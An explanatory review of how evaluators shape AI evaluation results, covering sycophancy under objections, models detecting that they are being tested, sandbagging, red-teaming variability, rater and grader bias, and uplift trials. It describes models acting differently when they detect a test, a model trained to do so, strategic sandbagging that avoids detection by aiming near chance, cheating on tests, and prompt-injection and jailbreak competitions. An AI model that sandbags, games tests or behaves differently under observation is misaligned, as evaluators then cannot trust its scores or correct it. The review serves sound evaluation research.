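A developer would choose Sonnet 4.6 from this list after testing only with stated opinions, but Sonnet 5 after testing only with mild doubt. Across ten models, the two kinds of objection produced almost unrelated rankings. Insults changed the models' answers least, so hostility seems to matter less than polite disagreement.

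The models gave way much more often when their own repeated verdicts on a situation had been split. Both kinds of objection had an effect nearly 40 points larger in those situations than in ones where the model had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21. That could be reasonable, since a person who is unsure has more reason to listen. Sonnet 5's behavior was harder to justify, because the stated opinion also changed its verdict in 17.5% more cases where it had been completely consistent.

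Small models differ just as much. In the experiment on two small models, bare doubt worked better than an appeal to emotion on Qwen but worse on Llama. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that objections with no content overturned 38.6% of usable answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 10.7% from Mistral 7B.

### Praise and criticism during a long task

Someone supervising an AI agent may praise or criticise it many times before it finishes a job. None of the experiments above directly tested whether this repeated feedback affects the agent's success.

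The PLUM experiment varied the tone of earlier messages. In English, average text quality was 0.627 after a polite conversation, 0.594 after a rude one and 0.595 with no earlier conversation. In Hindi and Spanish, scores after polite and rude conversations differed by less than 0.005. The English difference may come partly from the scoring, because one of the eight measures gives a higher score to responses that resemble the user's earlier messages, and a model's courteous reply probably resembles a courteous message more than an insult.

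Experimenters could also easily confuse the effect of criticism with the effect of the information in it. A coding agent can learn where to look from "the login test still fails" but not from "this is hopeless". Kluger and DeNisi's distinction between feedback about the task and feedback about the person would be useful here. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give an agent the same facts at the same points in a job, in warm, neutral or harsh wording, and check the finished work with automatic tests. The job should be long enough for the remarks to accumulate, because earlier messages usually stay in the model's input and ten harsh comments may not have the same effect as one.

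## When a model infers that it is being tested, and by whom

A model may react to a test even if the evaluator gives no name and offers no praise, threat or objection, because the prompt itself can look like a test. Lettered answer options, a shop called "Test Electronics Store" or a request that no real customer would make can all reveal the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it rather than using it for a real task. The term covers what researchers can measure in a model's text and internal states, and doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

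### Encoding, stating and acting

A model may encode the difference between a test and real use in its activations, write that it seems to be in a test, or behave differently as a result. Each can happen without the others, and researchers measure them in different ways.

| What the model does | How researchers measure it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encodes the difference | Train a probe on its activations | The probe may be detecting formatting |
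| States that it is in a test | Read its written reasoning, usually with a second model | A model can recognise a test without writing so |
| Acts on it | Change the cues or the activations and compare behaviour | The change may affect behaviour directly |

Researchers can also ask models directly whether a conversation is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 conversation transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

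These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the question tells them to look for one. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit, though they admit that a model might also hide its ability to recognize a test. The scores also depended on which model had taken part in the conversation, and this explained 11% of the variation in the judgments. All the judging models rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models.

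### Do probes detect tests or formatting?

To look for the difference inside a model, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in a pair might tell the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probe works as follows:

direction = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

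score = (activations for a new prompt · direction) / length of direction

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (4, 8) for real users and (1, 4) for evaluators. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A new prompt with activations (5, 5) scores (15 + 20)/5 = 7 and one with (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, so the first looks more like real use. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it is writing.

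In all six open-weight models that Heidari and colleagues tested, the probe separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (stage of processing). But real chats and benchmark questions also differ in layout, length and subject. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* describes a test that separated format from purpose by including real requests that looked like benchmark questions and test questions that looked like chat. Probes responded overwhelmingly to the benchmark format and didn't generalize to free-form prompts.

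Asking models directly has the same weakness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models whether ordinary transcripts were tests. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. Both had been calling almost anything in benchmark format a test.

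Much of the evidence for evaluation awareness shows only that models recognise the format of a test. They may also recognise its purpose, since Nayan and colleagues cite work in which probes trained on pairs that separated format from purpose did find a signal of purpose. The distinction matters less than it seems when interpreting a benchmark score, because if a model is more cautious whenever it sees lettered options, the score won't predict its behaviour in ordinary chat, whether or not it has inferred that it is being tested.

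### How often models mention the test

Most models seldom write that they are being tested. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty benchmark contained no sign of it. Harmful requests seem to prompt such remarks more often. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and the set of requests.

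Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe's score for each prompt with how clearly the model mentioned a test. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for most models it was no higher than a random direction gave. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the models mention tests so rarely that the correlation couldn't have been high. If a model mentioned a test in 5% of its responses, and those were exactly the 5% of prompts that the probe rated most test-like, the correlation would still be only about 0.38.

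Steering gives clearer evidence of a link. When the researchers pushed activations in the "evaluator" direction, models mentioned tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. It also seems possible for a model's behaviour to change while it writes little or nothing about a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. Under steering, the model acted more as if it were in a test, but its remarks about being tested did not rise to match. Because the model was built for the purpose, the result shows only that this can happen.

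### Ability scores

So far, recognising a test has had little measurable effect on models' ability. Ahmed and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the same arithmetic problems in both exam-like and casual wording. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompt looked like a test.

| Test cue | Runs per condition | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
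| Marking instructions in English | 50 | +2 | +12 |
| "Your reasoning will be reviewed" | 24 | −4 | +8 |
| Marking instructions in Urdu | 24 | +8 | −13 |

At an accuracy of around 75%, the standard error of these differences is about 9 points with 50 runs and 12 or 13 points with 24 runs. None of the six differences is clearly different from zero, and they average about 2 points. An effect of 5 points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

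The form of the answers changed much more. With the English marking instructions, the model's reasoning was longer by about 300 characters or more, and the share of replies that gave only the final number fell by at least 40 percentage points. But those prompts also included an instruction to show the steps, while the casual ones included an instruction to give only the answer, so the model may just have been following instructions.

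On code-repair tasks at high reasoning effort, test-like wording raised the share of correctly formatted answers by 26 percentage points but didn't change the share whose code passed the checks. Someone grading mainly on presentation would have recorded a large improvement in programming.

Feng and colleagues changed the model's internal activity and kept the prompt the same. They identified 5,000 neurons (single units inside the model) whose activity differed when a model was writing about being tested, and held each at its usual level for other text. Mentions of tests fell to at most 1.4% of responses, and accuracy on general-ability benchmarks stayed the same. This is better evidence than the arithmetic experiment that awareness of being tested doesn't affect ability scores, although models may seldom have mentioned a test on those benchmarks before the change.

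### Safety behaviour

Refusals are more sensitive. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. They compared how often the models refused the same requests with and without a short notice placed before them.

| Notice | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
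| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 points | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal, scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The last notice raised refusals of harmful requests for every model in every language. Telling these models that they are in a safety test will therefore tend to make them look safer than they are in everyday use. The experiment doesn't show how much their behavior changes when they have to infer that they are being tested.

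Other comparisons found smaller or less consistent effects. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, both plain and with different framings. On average the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both statements made models more cautious, but compliance differed by only one percentage point between them. Of 140 comparisons between a framing and the plain request, 21 were significant. The largest increase in compliance was 30 percentage points, for a small Qwen model told that the situation was hypothetical. Garg and colleagues also cite a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap of more than 1%.

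Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, steered three models towards or away from awareness of being tested. They then gave the models harmful tasks that required a tool, such as forging a transcript from a real university. The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks.

| Model | No steering | Towards awareness | Away from awareness |
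| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 22% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 12% | 28% | 9% |

Greater awareness of being tested made two of the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because a test has no real victims. Qwen3 became more likely to comply when its awareness was reduced. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance when the models wrote long answers instead of using a tool.

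Steering may also affect refusal directly, rather than through the model's recognition of a test. Feng and colleagues found evidence of this in QwQ-32B, where holding the 5,000 neurons steady made the model refuse less, even in responses that never mentioned a test. The disappearance of remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, and about half came from the neurons' own contribution to refusal. This result conflicts with the one in the table, where steering QwQ away from awareness made it carry out fewer harmful tasks. The two experiments used different requests and interventions, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

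### "Testing my ability" and "testing my limits"

Some of the inconsistency may come from what a model thinks the test is about. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of the 55 harmful requests that had prompted the most remarks about testing. They sorted the responses by what the model had written in its reasoning.

| What the reasoning mentioned | Refused |
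| --- | --- |
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of what the model can do | 42.6% |
| A test of what the model is willing to do | 79.8% |

When Zhuang and Aranguri compared responses to the same request, the model complied 57% of the time if it mentioned a test of ability and 25% if it mentioned a test of its limits, so the difference is not just due to some requests being worse than others. Responses that mentioned either kind of test had a higher refusal rate than those that mentioned neither. The common description of the two ideas as having opposite effects is therefore true only when they are compared with each other.

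To see whether the remarks affect behaviour, the researchers took responses that hadn't mentioned a test, replaced a sentence of the reasoning with a remark about one, and let the model continue. Ten of eleven remarks moved compliance in the predicted direction, compared with the neutral "The user is testing me." A remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse produced compliance rates 22 points apart. (One passage of the results states the direction the other way round, apparently by swapping compliance and refusal, but the discussion is consistent with the main finding.)

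So an overall rate of evaluation awareness is of little use for predicting how a model will behave. If a developer halves the number of remarks a model makes about being tested, but most of the removed remarks are about ability tests, the refusal rate may hardly change.

### What developers and outside evaluators report

Developers now discuss this problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's testing. In 2025 Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail and more serious misconduct (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often written that the scenarios were tests, so the company didn't trust its behaviour to be representative.

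In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal states largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has seen "only modest behavioral effects" so far. That agrees fairly well with the experiments on open-weight models, but a developer looking for such effects needs something to compare tests with, ideally real use that the model can't tell apart from a test.

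In a case that Heidari and colleagues mention, the outside evaluator Apollo Research declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often wrote about being evaluated. Declining was reasonable, since good behaviour in a test that the model has identified is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This doesn't mean the model would have behaved badly otherwise.

### Does it matter who is watching?

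A model might also respond to who the evaluator is. When Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named both Apollo and METR, another outside evaluator, in its reasoning. Models can evidently guess at who is testing them sometimes, but a correct guess doesn't necessarily change what they do.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) tested this directly. In each of 100 debates, four copies of GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether AI is conscious. Their system prompt included a notice of who, if anyone, was observing. The researchers measured vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. If a round has 300 different words out of 500, the ratio is 0.6, and a rise to 0.75 in the last round counts as a 25% increase.

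| Notice | Debates | Average increase | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University researchers observe and evaluate | 20 | 24.9% | 5.4 |
| Someone observes and evaluates, no institution named | 20 | 24.2% | 7.9 |
| An automated AI auditor observes and evaluates, no humans | 19 | 22.2% | 9.3 |
| Nobody observes | 20 | 20.6% | 7.7 |
| University researchers are the audience but don't evaluate | 20 | 17.7% | 8.0 |

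Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that human evaluators have a stronger effect than an AI auditor. The gap between the first and third rows is 2.7 points, and its standard error is:

√(5.39²/20 + 9.30²/19) ≈ 2.5

The gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large more than a quarter of the time. An experiment would need about 120 debates per condition to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference in vocabulary was between researchers who evaluate and researchers who are only the audience.

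The paper also describes the AI-auditor condition in one passage as a reworded version of the condition in which nobody observes, so it isn't entirely clear what the models read. It reports two independent runs of four conditions, and three of the four averages matched to the first decimal place. With debates this variable, two independent averages would typically differ by one or two points, so the close match is a reason to check whether the runs were separate.

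Even a reliable effect on vocabulary would not be an effect on ability. A wider vocabulary might please a grader, but it wouldn't help a model solve an equation. The debate has no right answer, and the researchers found that the models made much the same arguments in every condition.

The safety-team notice in Garg and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that the observer matters. Telling models that an AI safety team would review the logs raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7) compared with telling them that the logs would be used to improve the service. Refusals rose for all four models in all six languages. But the notice also said that the team would check compliance with usage policies, so the models may have been responding to the reminder of the rules rather than to the team.

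### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or performing below one's capability on a test, can be strategic. Suppose a developer has announced that it will restrict any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous biology. A model that had information about this rule, recognised the test and tended to avoid restrictions could get enough questions wrong to score 40%. The evaluator's identity could strongly affect whether a model does this, because a university student, unlike a developer, usually can't restrict it.

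A model can also sandbag by habit, without recognizing that it is being tested. Training it to avoid dangerous biology may lower its score, much as Claude's refusal to discuss bombs with a Russian villager lowered its score in physics. A model that doesn't know the answers will also score low, and an evaluator can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

A score too low to be explained by ignorance suggests that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Guessing on 100 questions with four options each gives about 25%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. A model that scores 10% is more than three standard errors below that, so it probably knows enough to avoid the right answers. A model that sandbagged more carefully, aiming for 25% or 40%, would leave no such sign.

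A model that recognises a test can also raise its score. Li and colleagues note that models may use this knowledge to cheat, for instance by looking for the published answers instead of solving the problem. As with Clever Hans, the score would then overstate the capability the test was meant to measure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that monitoring found no cases of sandbagging, which is mildly reassuring. The card also describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

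### Experiments that models have read about

Orne's volunteers had to guess what an experimenter hoped to find, but a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the famous experiments and their results. If the model then behaves as people did in one of those experiments, it may be reproducing the textbook account.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three open-weight models a text version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, with scripted accomplices. In the original, people say which of several lines matches another after a group of accomplices has given the same wrong answer, and about a third of their answers follow the group. When the prompt presented the experiment as a routine task, none of the models conformed on the textbook version. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed 83% of the time, more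 than twice the human rate, while the two Llama models stayed at or near zero.

When it conformed, gpt-oss-120B sometimes stated the correct line and then gave the group's answer. A line-matching test would have recorded a sharp drop in accuracy, although the model could still do the task. When invented symbols replaced the lines and the prompt named the experiment, the model conformed 39% of the time, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the familiar version.

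Llama 3.3 70B seems to have relied more on familiarity. When Bose named the experiment and told the model that it valued group harmony, it conformed 46% of the time with lines and 4% with the invented symbols. In gpt-oss-120B, naming the experiment made no real difference to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. That model never showed the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a project because of what they have already spent.

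Bose supplied the experiment's name, so the results don't show whether models recognise such studies on their own. The unnamed textbook version included the lines and the unanimous group but produced no conformity. Either the models didn't recognise it, or recognising it wasn't enough to make them conform. The name may also have worked as an instruction, since mentioning a "conformity experiment" in the prompt hints at what to do. Giving a model the wrong experiment's name would help to separate these explanations.

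Research on experimenter effects in models has the same problem. Psychology textbooks describe what happens when an intimidating examiner or an encouraging teacher runs a test, so a prompt that introduces such a person may lead a model to act out the published result. Researchers could reduce that risk by using invented situations with the same structure, as Bose did, or by looking for effects that no textbook predicts.

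## Red teamers and raters as a source of variation

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A benchmark has the same questions whoever runs it, but red teamers write their own, so the results depend partly on their skill. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure. If one team succeeds in 30% of its attempts on a chatbot and another team succeeds in 15% of its attempts on a rival chatbot, the first chatbot may be weaker, or the team testing it may have had better people, more time, higher pay or more useful instructions.

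Time alone can produce almost any result if one success is enough to count a goal as achieved. When each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison that counted the best of 392 responses to each request for one attack method but only a single response for the other. The reported success rates of 89% and 31% are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

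### A few people find most of the failures

Anthropic ran one of the first large red-teaming exercises in 2021 and 2022, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on the company's early models. About 50 of them made 80% of the attacks. The researchers also estimated each person's effectiveness and found that some were clearly better than others at drawing out harmful replies.

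Later contests have had equally uneven results. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes one with 11 challenges, in which roughly a third of the players solved all of them and many solved very few. A team of five players picked at random would include nobody from that top third about 13% of the time, and three or more people from it about 21% of the time. Some low scorers may have lost interest, so the gap may reflect persistence as well as skill.

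One person can also change the findings for many models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by hiding instructions in material such as emails and web pages. One participant wrote the largest family of near-identical attacks, a set of 63 that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

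*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), a study of attacks on ordinary computer networks, found that stable differences between attackers accounted for 25.5% of the variance in how often they used various techniques. This figure is only a rough guide to red teaming, because the study measured activity rather than success and the targets weren't AI systems.

### Instructions, pay and background

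Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers for each set of five conversations, and some responded by reusing a template and changing a word or two each time. None of the crowdworkers tried to get the models to write malicious code. Ganguli and colleagues kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, but note that they could have mentioned such attacks. Anthropic staff who attacked the models informally found successful kinds of attack that the crowdworkers had missed.

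Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that they differed on 13 dimensions, including time limits, which ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. To isolate the effect of instructions, they rewrote five real sets into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five target models.

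| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions, including which kind of harm to look for, accounts for nearly as much variation as the choice of target. That probably overstates the importance of instructions, because all five targets came from two families of models. In Dziemian's competition, with 13 models from many developers, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The effects of examples and definitions are also uncertain, because the original five sets with or without them also differed in other ways. The result for length is based on 45 versions, but the analysis treats the many attacks from each version as independent evidence. The same clustering problem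 arises when participants share an experimenter.

Red teamers' backgrounds could affect which failures they think to look for. Of the 115 crowdworkers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, 94 were white, but the survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare anyone's background with their success. *STAR* (2024) notes that men often outnumbered women in earlier red teams, and that most red teaming is in English, which leaves out many groups. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people who were targets of a stereotype tried to elicit biased replies about their own group. Their most common approach, a form of role play, succeeded 70.3% of the time. The participants struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success, so a shorter session would have made the system look safer. All of them tested for bias against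 their own group, so the study can't show whether outsiders would have done worse.

### Two teams and two systems

Suppose two teams of five people test two systems, and each person makes 20 attempts. The table shows how often each team would succeed against each system.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North team | 40% | 50% |
| South team | 20% | 30% |

System B is weaker, because either team breaks it 10 points more often than A. But the North team tests only A and succeeds 40% of the time, while the South team tests only B and succeeds 30% of the time. Anyone comparing the two figures would conclude that A is weaker by 10 points. The gap they see combines two differences:

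(A − B) + (North − South) = −10 + 20 = +10

Nobody can recover the two differences from their sum, and more attempts by the same ten people wouldn't help.

Crossing teams with systems fixes this. Each person makes 10 attempts on A and 10 on B, which keeps the total number of attempts the same. The North team now succeeds in 40% of its attempts on A and 50% on B, and the South team in 20% and 30%. Subtracting each team's result on A from its result on B cancels out the team's skill, and both teams find B weaker by 10 percentage points.

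Dividing ten people between the systems at random would be fair on average but very imprecise. If individual success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between two teams of five has a standard error of:

√(15²/5 + 15²/5) ≈ 9.5 points

In a crossed design, each person tests both A and B, which gives one difference per person. If the ten differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of their average is 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. Chance in the individual attempts adds to both figures.

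When red teamers test two systems, half should start with system A and half with system B, because they improve with practice. They also shouldn't know which system is which. If one team finds A weaker and the other finds B weaker, having both teams test both systems will reveal the disagreement, though it won't produce a single right answer.

Some red-teaming exercises come close to this design. Anthropic assigned crowdworkers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had. The main results held after Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for especially prolific and especially effective workers. In Dziemian's competition, participants chose which models to attack, but the organisers disguised the models' names differently for each person, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers.

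Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to break in both the competition (0.5% of attacks succeeded) and the rerun (2.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest to break in the competition by a wide margin, but in the rerun more attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%). The rerun isn't neutral either, because most of its attacks had originally succeeded against the less robust models.

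Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, sent each of 726 prompts by 26 red teamers to all four models. The share of harmful responses ranged from about 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 62% for Pixtral 12B. Because every model received the same prompts, differences between attackers can't explain that range. But the red teamers had only one turn per prompt, so the test didn't measure their skill at adapting to a model's replies.

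### Who decides what counts as a failure

Someone has to judge whether the response to an attack was harmful. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers and the original attacker reached 0.32 on a five-point rating of the attack's success. The reviewers alone reached 0.55 on a yes-or-no judgement.

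Van Doren and Ford's 17 trained annotators agreed much more closely, at about 0.80 on a similar scale. They didn't know which model had written a response and weren't allowed to rate responses to their own prompts.

Raters agree less when the material is contentious. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people evenly from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and collected 20 to 30 or more ratings for each of 1,000 AI-generated images. Agreement was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had favoured images that divided earlier raters.

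The differences between groups were statistically significant but small. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest group compared with the oldest. When raters judged how harmful other people would find an image, the figures for race and gender fell to 53% and 52%. A rater's group is therefore a poor predictor of their rating of a particular image.

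On some items the gap is much wider. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) gives the example of a chatbot that replied cheerfully to a user who wanted to look for "the lynching tree". Nine of the 25 white raters (36%) and 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%) called the conversation unsafe, so a majority vote in each group would have given opposite verdicts. The researchers chose this single conversation as an illustration, and with so few raters the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 61 percentage points.

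More ratings make an average more precise but do not show which raters are right. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations, and its raters still disagreed a great deal. Its creators say more work is needed to tell sincere differences of opinion from careless rating.

### When the rater knows the model's name

People judge a model partly by what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people use one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model. Before using it, people who read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The description had no effect on the quality of the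 finished work, which depended on the model people used.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings, including the preferences behind public leaderboards, measure users' expectations at least as much as the model. This is a good reason to distrust ratings by people who know which model they are using, but it doesn't apply to votes by people who don't know the models' names.

Names also affect language models that act as graders. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels shifted graders' preferences by up to 50 percentage points and could reverse a ranking. Text labelled as Claude's scored higher and text labelled as Gemini's scored lower, even when Gemini was the grader. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that such experiments can't separate self-preference from the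 effect of a name's reputation. Claude, for example, may favour text labelled "Claude" because the name is its own or because it has a good reputation.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, separated self-preference from the effect of reputation by changing which model GPT-4o was told it was. They asked it to match favourable and unfavourable words with the names GPT and Claude. With no stated identity, it favoured GPT in 51% of its choices, about chance level. This rose to 91% when the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT and fell to 0.4% when the prompt identified it as Claude. Reputation can't explain the change, because the names were the same each time. Matching words is very different from grading answers, but Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

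### Automated attackers and graders

A program doesn't get tired, but its attacks can be much less varied than a human team's. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), an attacking model with no special training wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. A version trained to elicit offensive replies got them more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had found one weakness and kept exploiting it, so its high success rate mostly reflected that weakness.

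The choice of attacking model can also affect which system looks safest. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) reports that different attackers produced inconsistent rankings of the same systems. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), giving the attacking model an expert persona with a motive and matching skills raised its success rate by as much as 68%, to 25.7%. Automation does make it easier to run each of several attackers against every system.

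Automated graders can favour their own work even when the author's name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions and favoured their own by an average of 1.24 places when the names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced this bias by 0.09 places. The graders were apparently responding to something in the answers, such as a familiar style, so hiding names isn't enough to prevent the bias. It is safer to use graders from developers whose systems aren't in the comparison.

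An outside grader can still make different mistakes with different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

recorded success rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of safe responses wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems both fail in 50% of attacks, and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. If the grader catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, the recorded failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second system's failures but wrongly flags 30% of its safe responses, the recorded rate is 60%. The second system then looks considerably less safe, even though both fail equally often and the grader is equally accurate on both.

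Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. To correct for this, people can check a sample of the grader's verdicts on each system and estimate how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses harmful behaviour. The corrected rate is the recorded rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for the second, or 50% for each. The correction depends on who does the checking, so a different panel could produce a different answer on contentious material.

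## Expectation and feedback in studies of people who work with and oversee AI

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. In a drug trial, patients can take identical pills without knowing which ones contain the drug. That is very hard to arrange with a chatbot, because people know whether they have one, and they would soon notice if a fake one gave useless answers. They can also usually guess what the researchers hope to find, and even the name "uplift trial" is a hint. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas the effect of a treatment can be zero or negative.

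People who know which group they are in may try harder or less hard because of it. Suppose a tool really adds 8 points to a test score. The people who get it are keen to try it, and their extra effort adds 3 more points. Those who don't get it are disappointed and score 4 points lower. The measured difference is then 8 + 3 + 4, or 15 points. If the second group instead tries harder to prove it can manage without the tool and gains 5 points, the difference is 8 + 3 − 5, or 6 points.

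Participants in the group without AI may also break the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that they can use commercial chatbots at home, and that search engines now show AI-written text. Both make the tool being tested look less useful than it is. In a trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology, this error is more worrying than the opposite one because it makes a model look safer than it is.

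*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance threshold for new claims (p below 0.005 instead of 0.05). This reduces false positives due to chance but doesn't correct for differences in effort. A larger trial would measure those differences more precisely without removing them.

Researchers can still blind people other than the participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with novices in a real laboratory. Independent adjudicators assessed the results, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before learning which group each novice had been in. These steps guard against generous marking and analyses chosen to produce a preferred result, but the novices still knew whether they had the AI.

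### Help from an AI that isn't there

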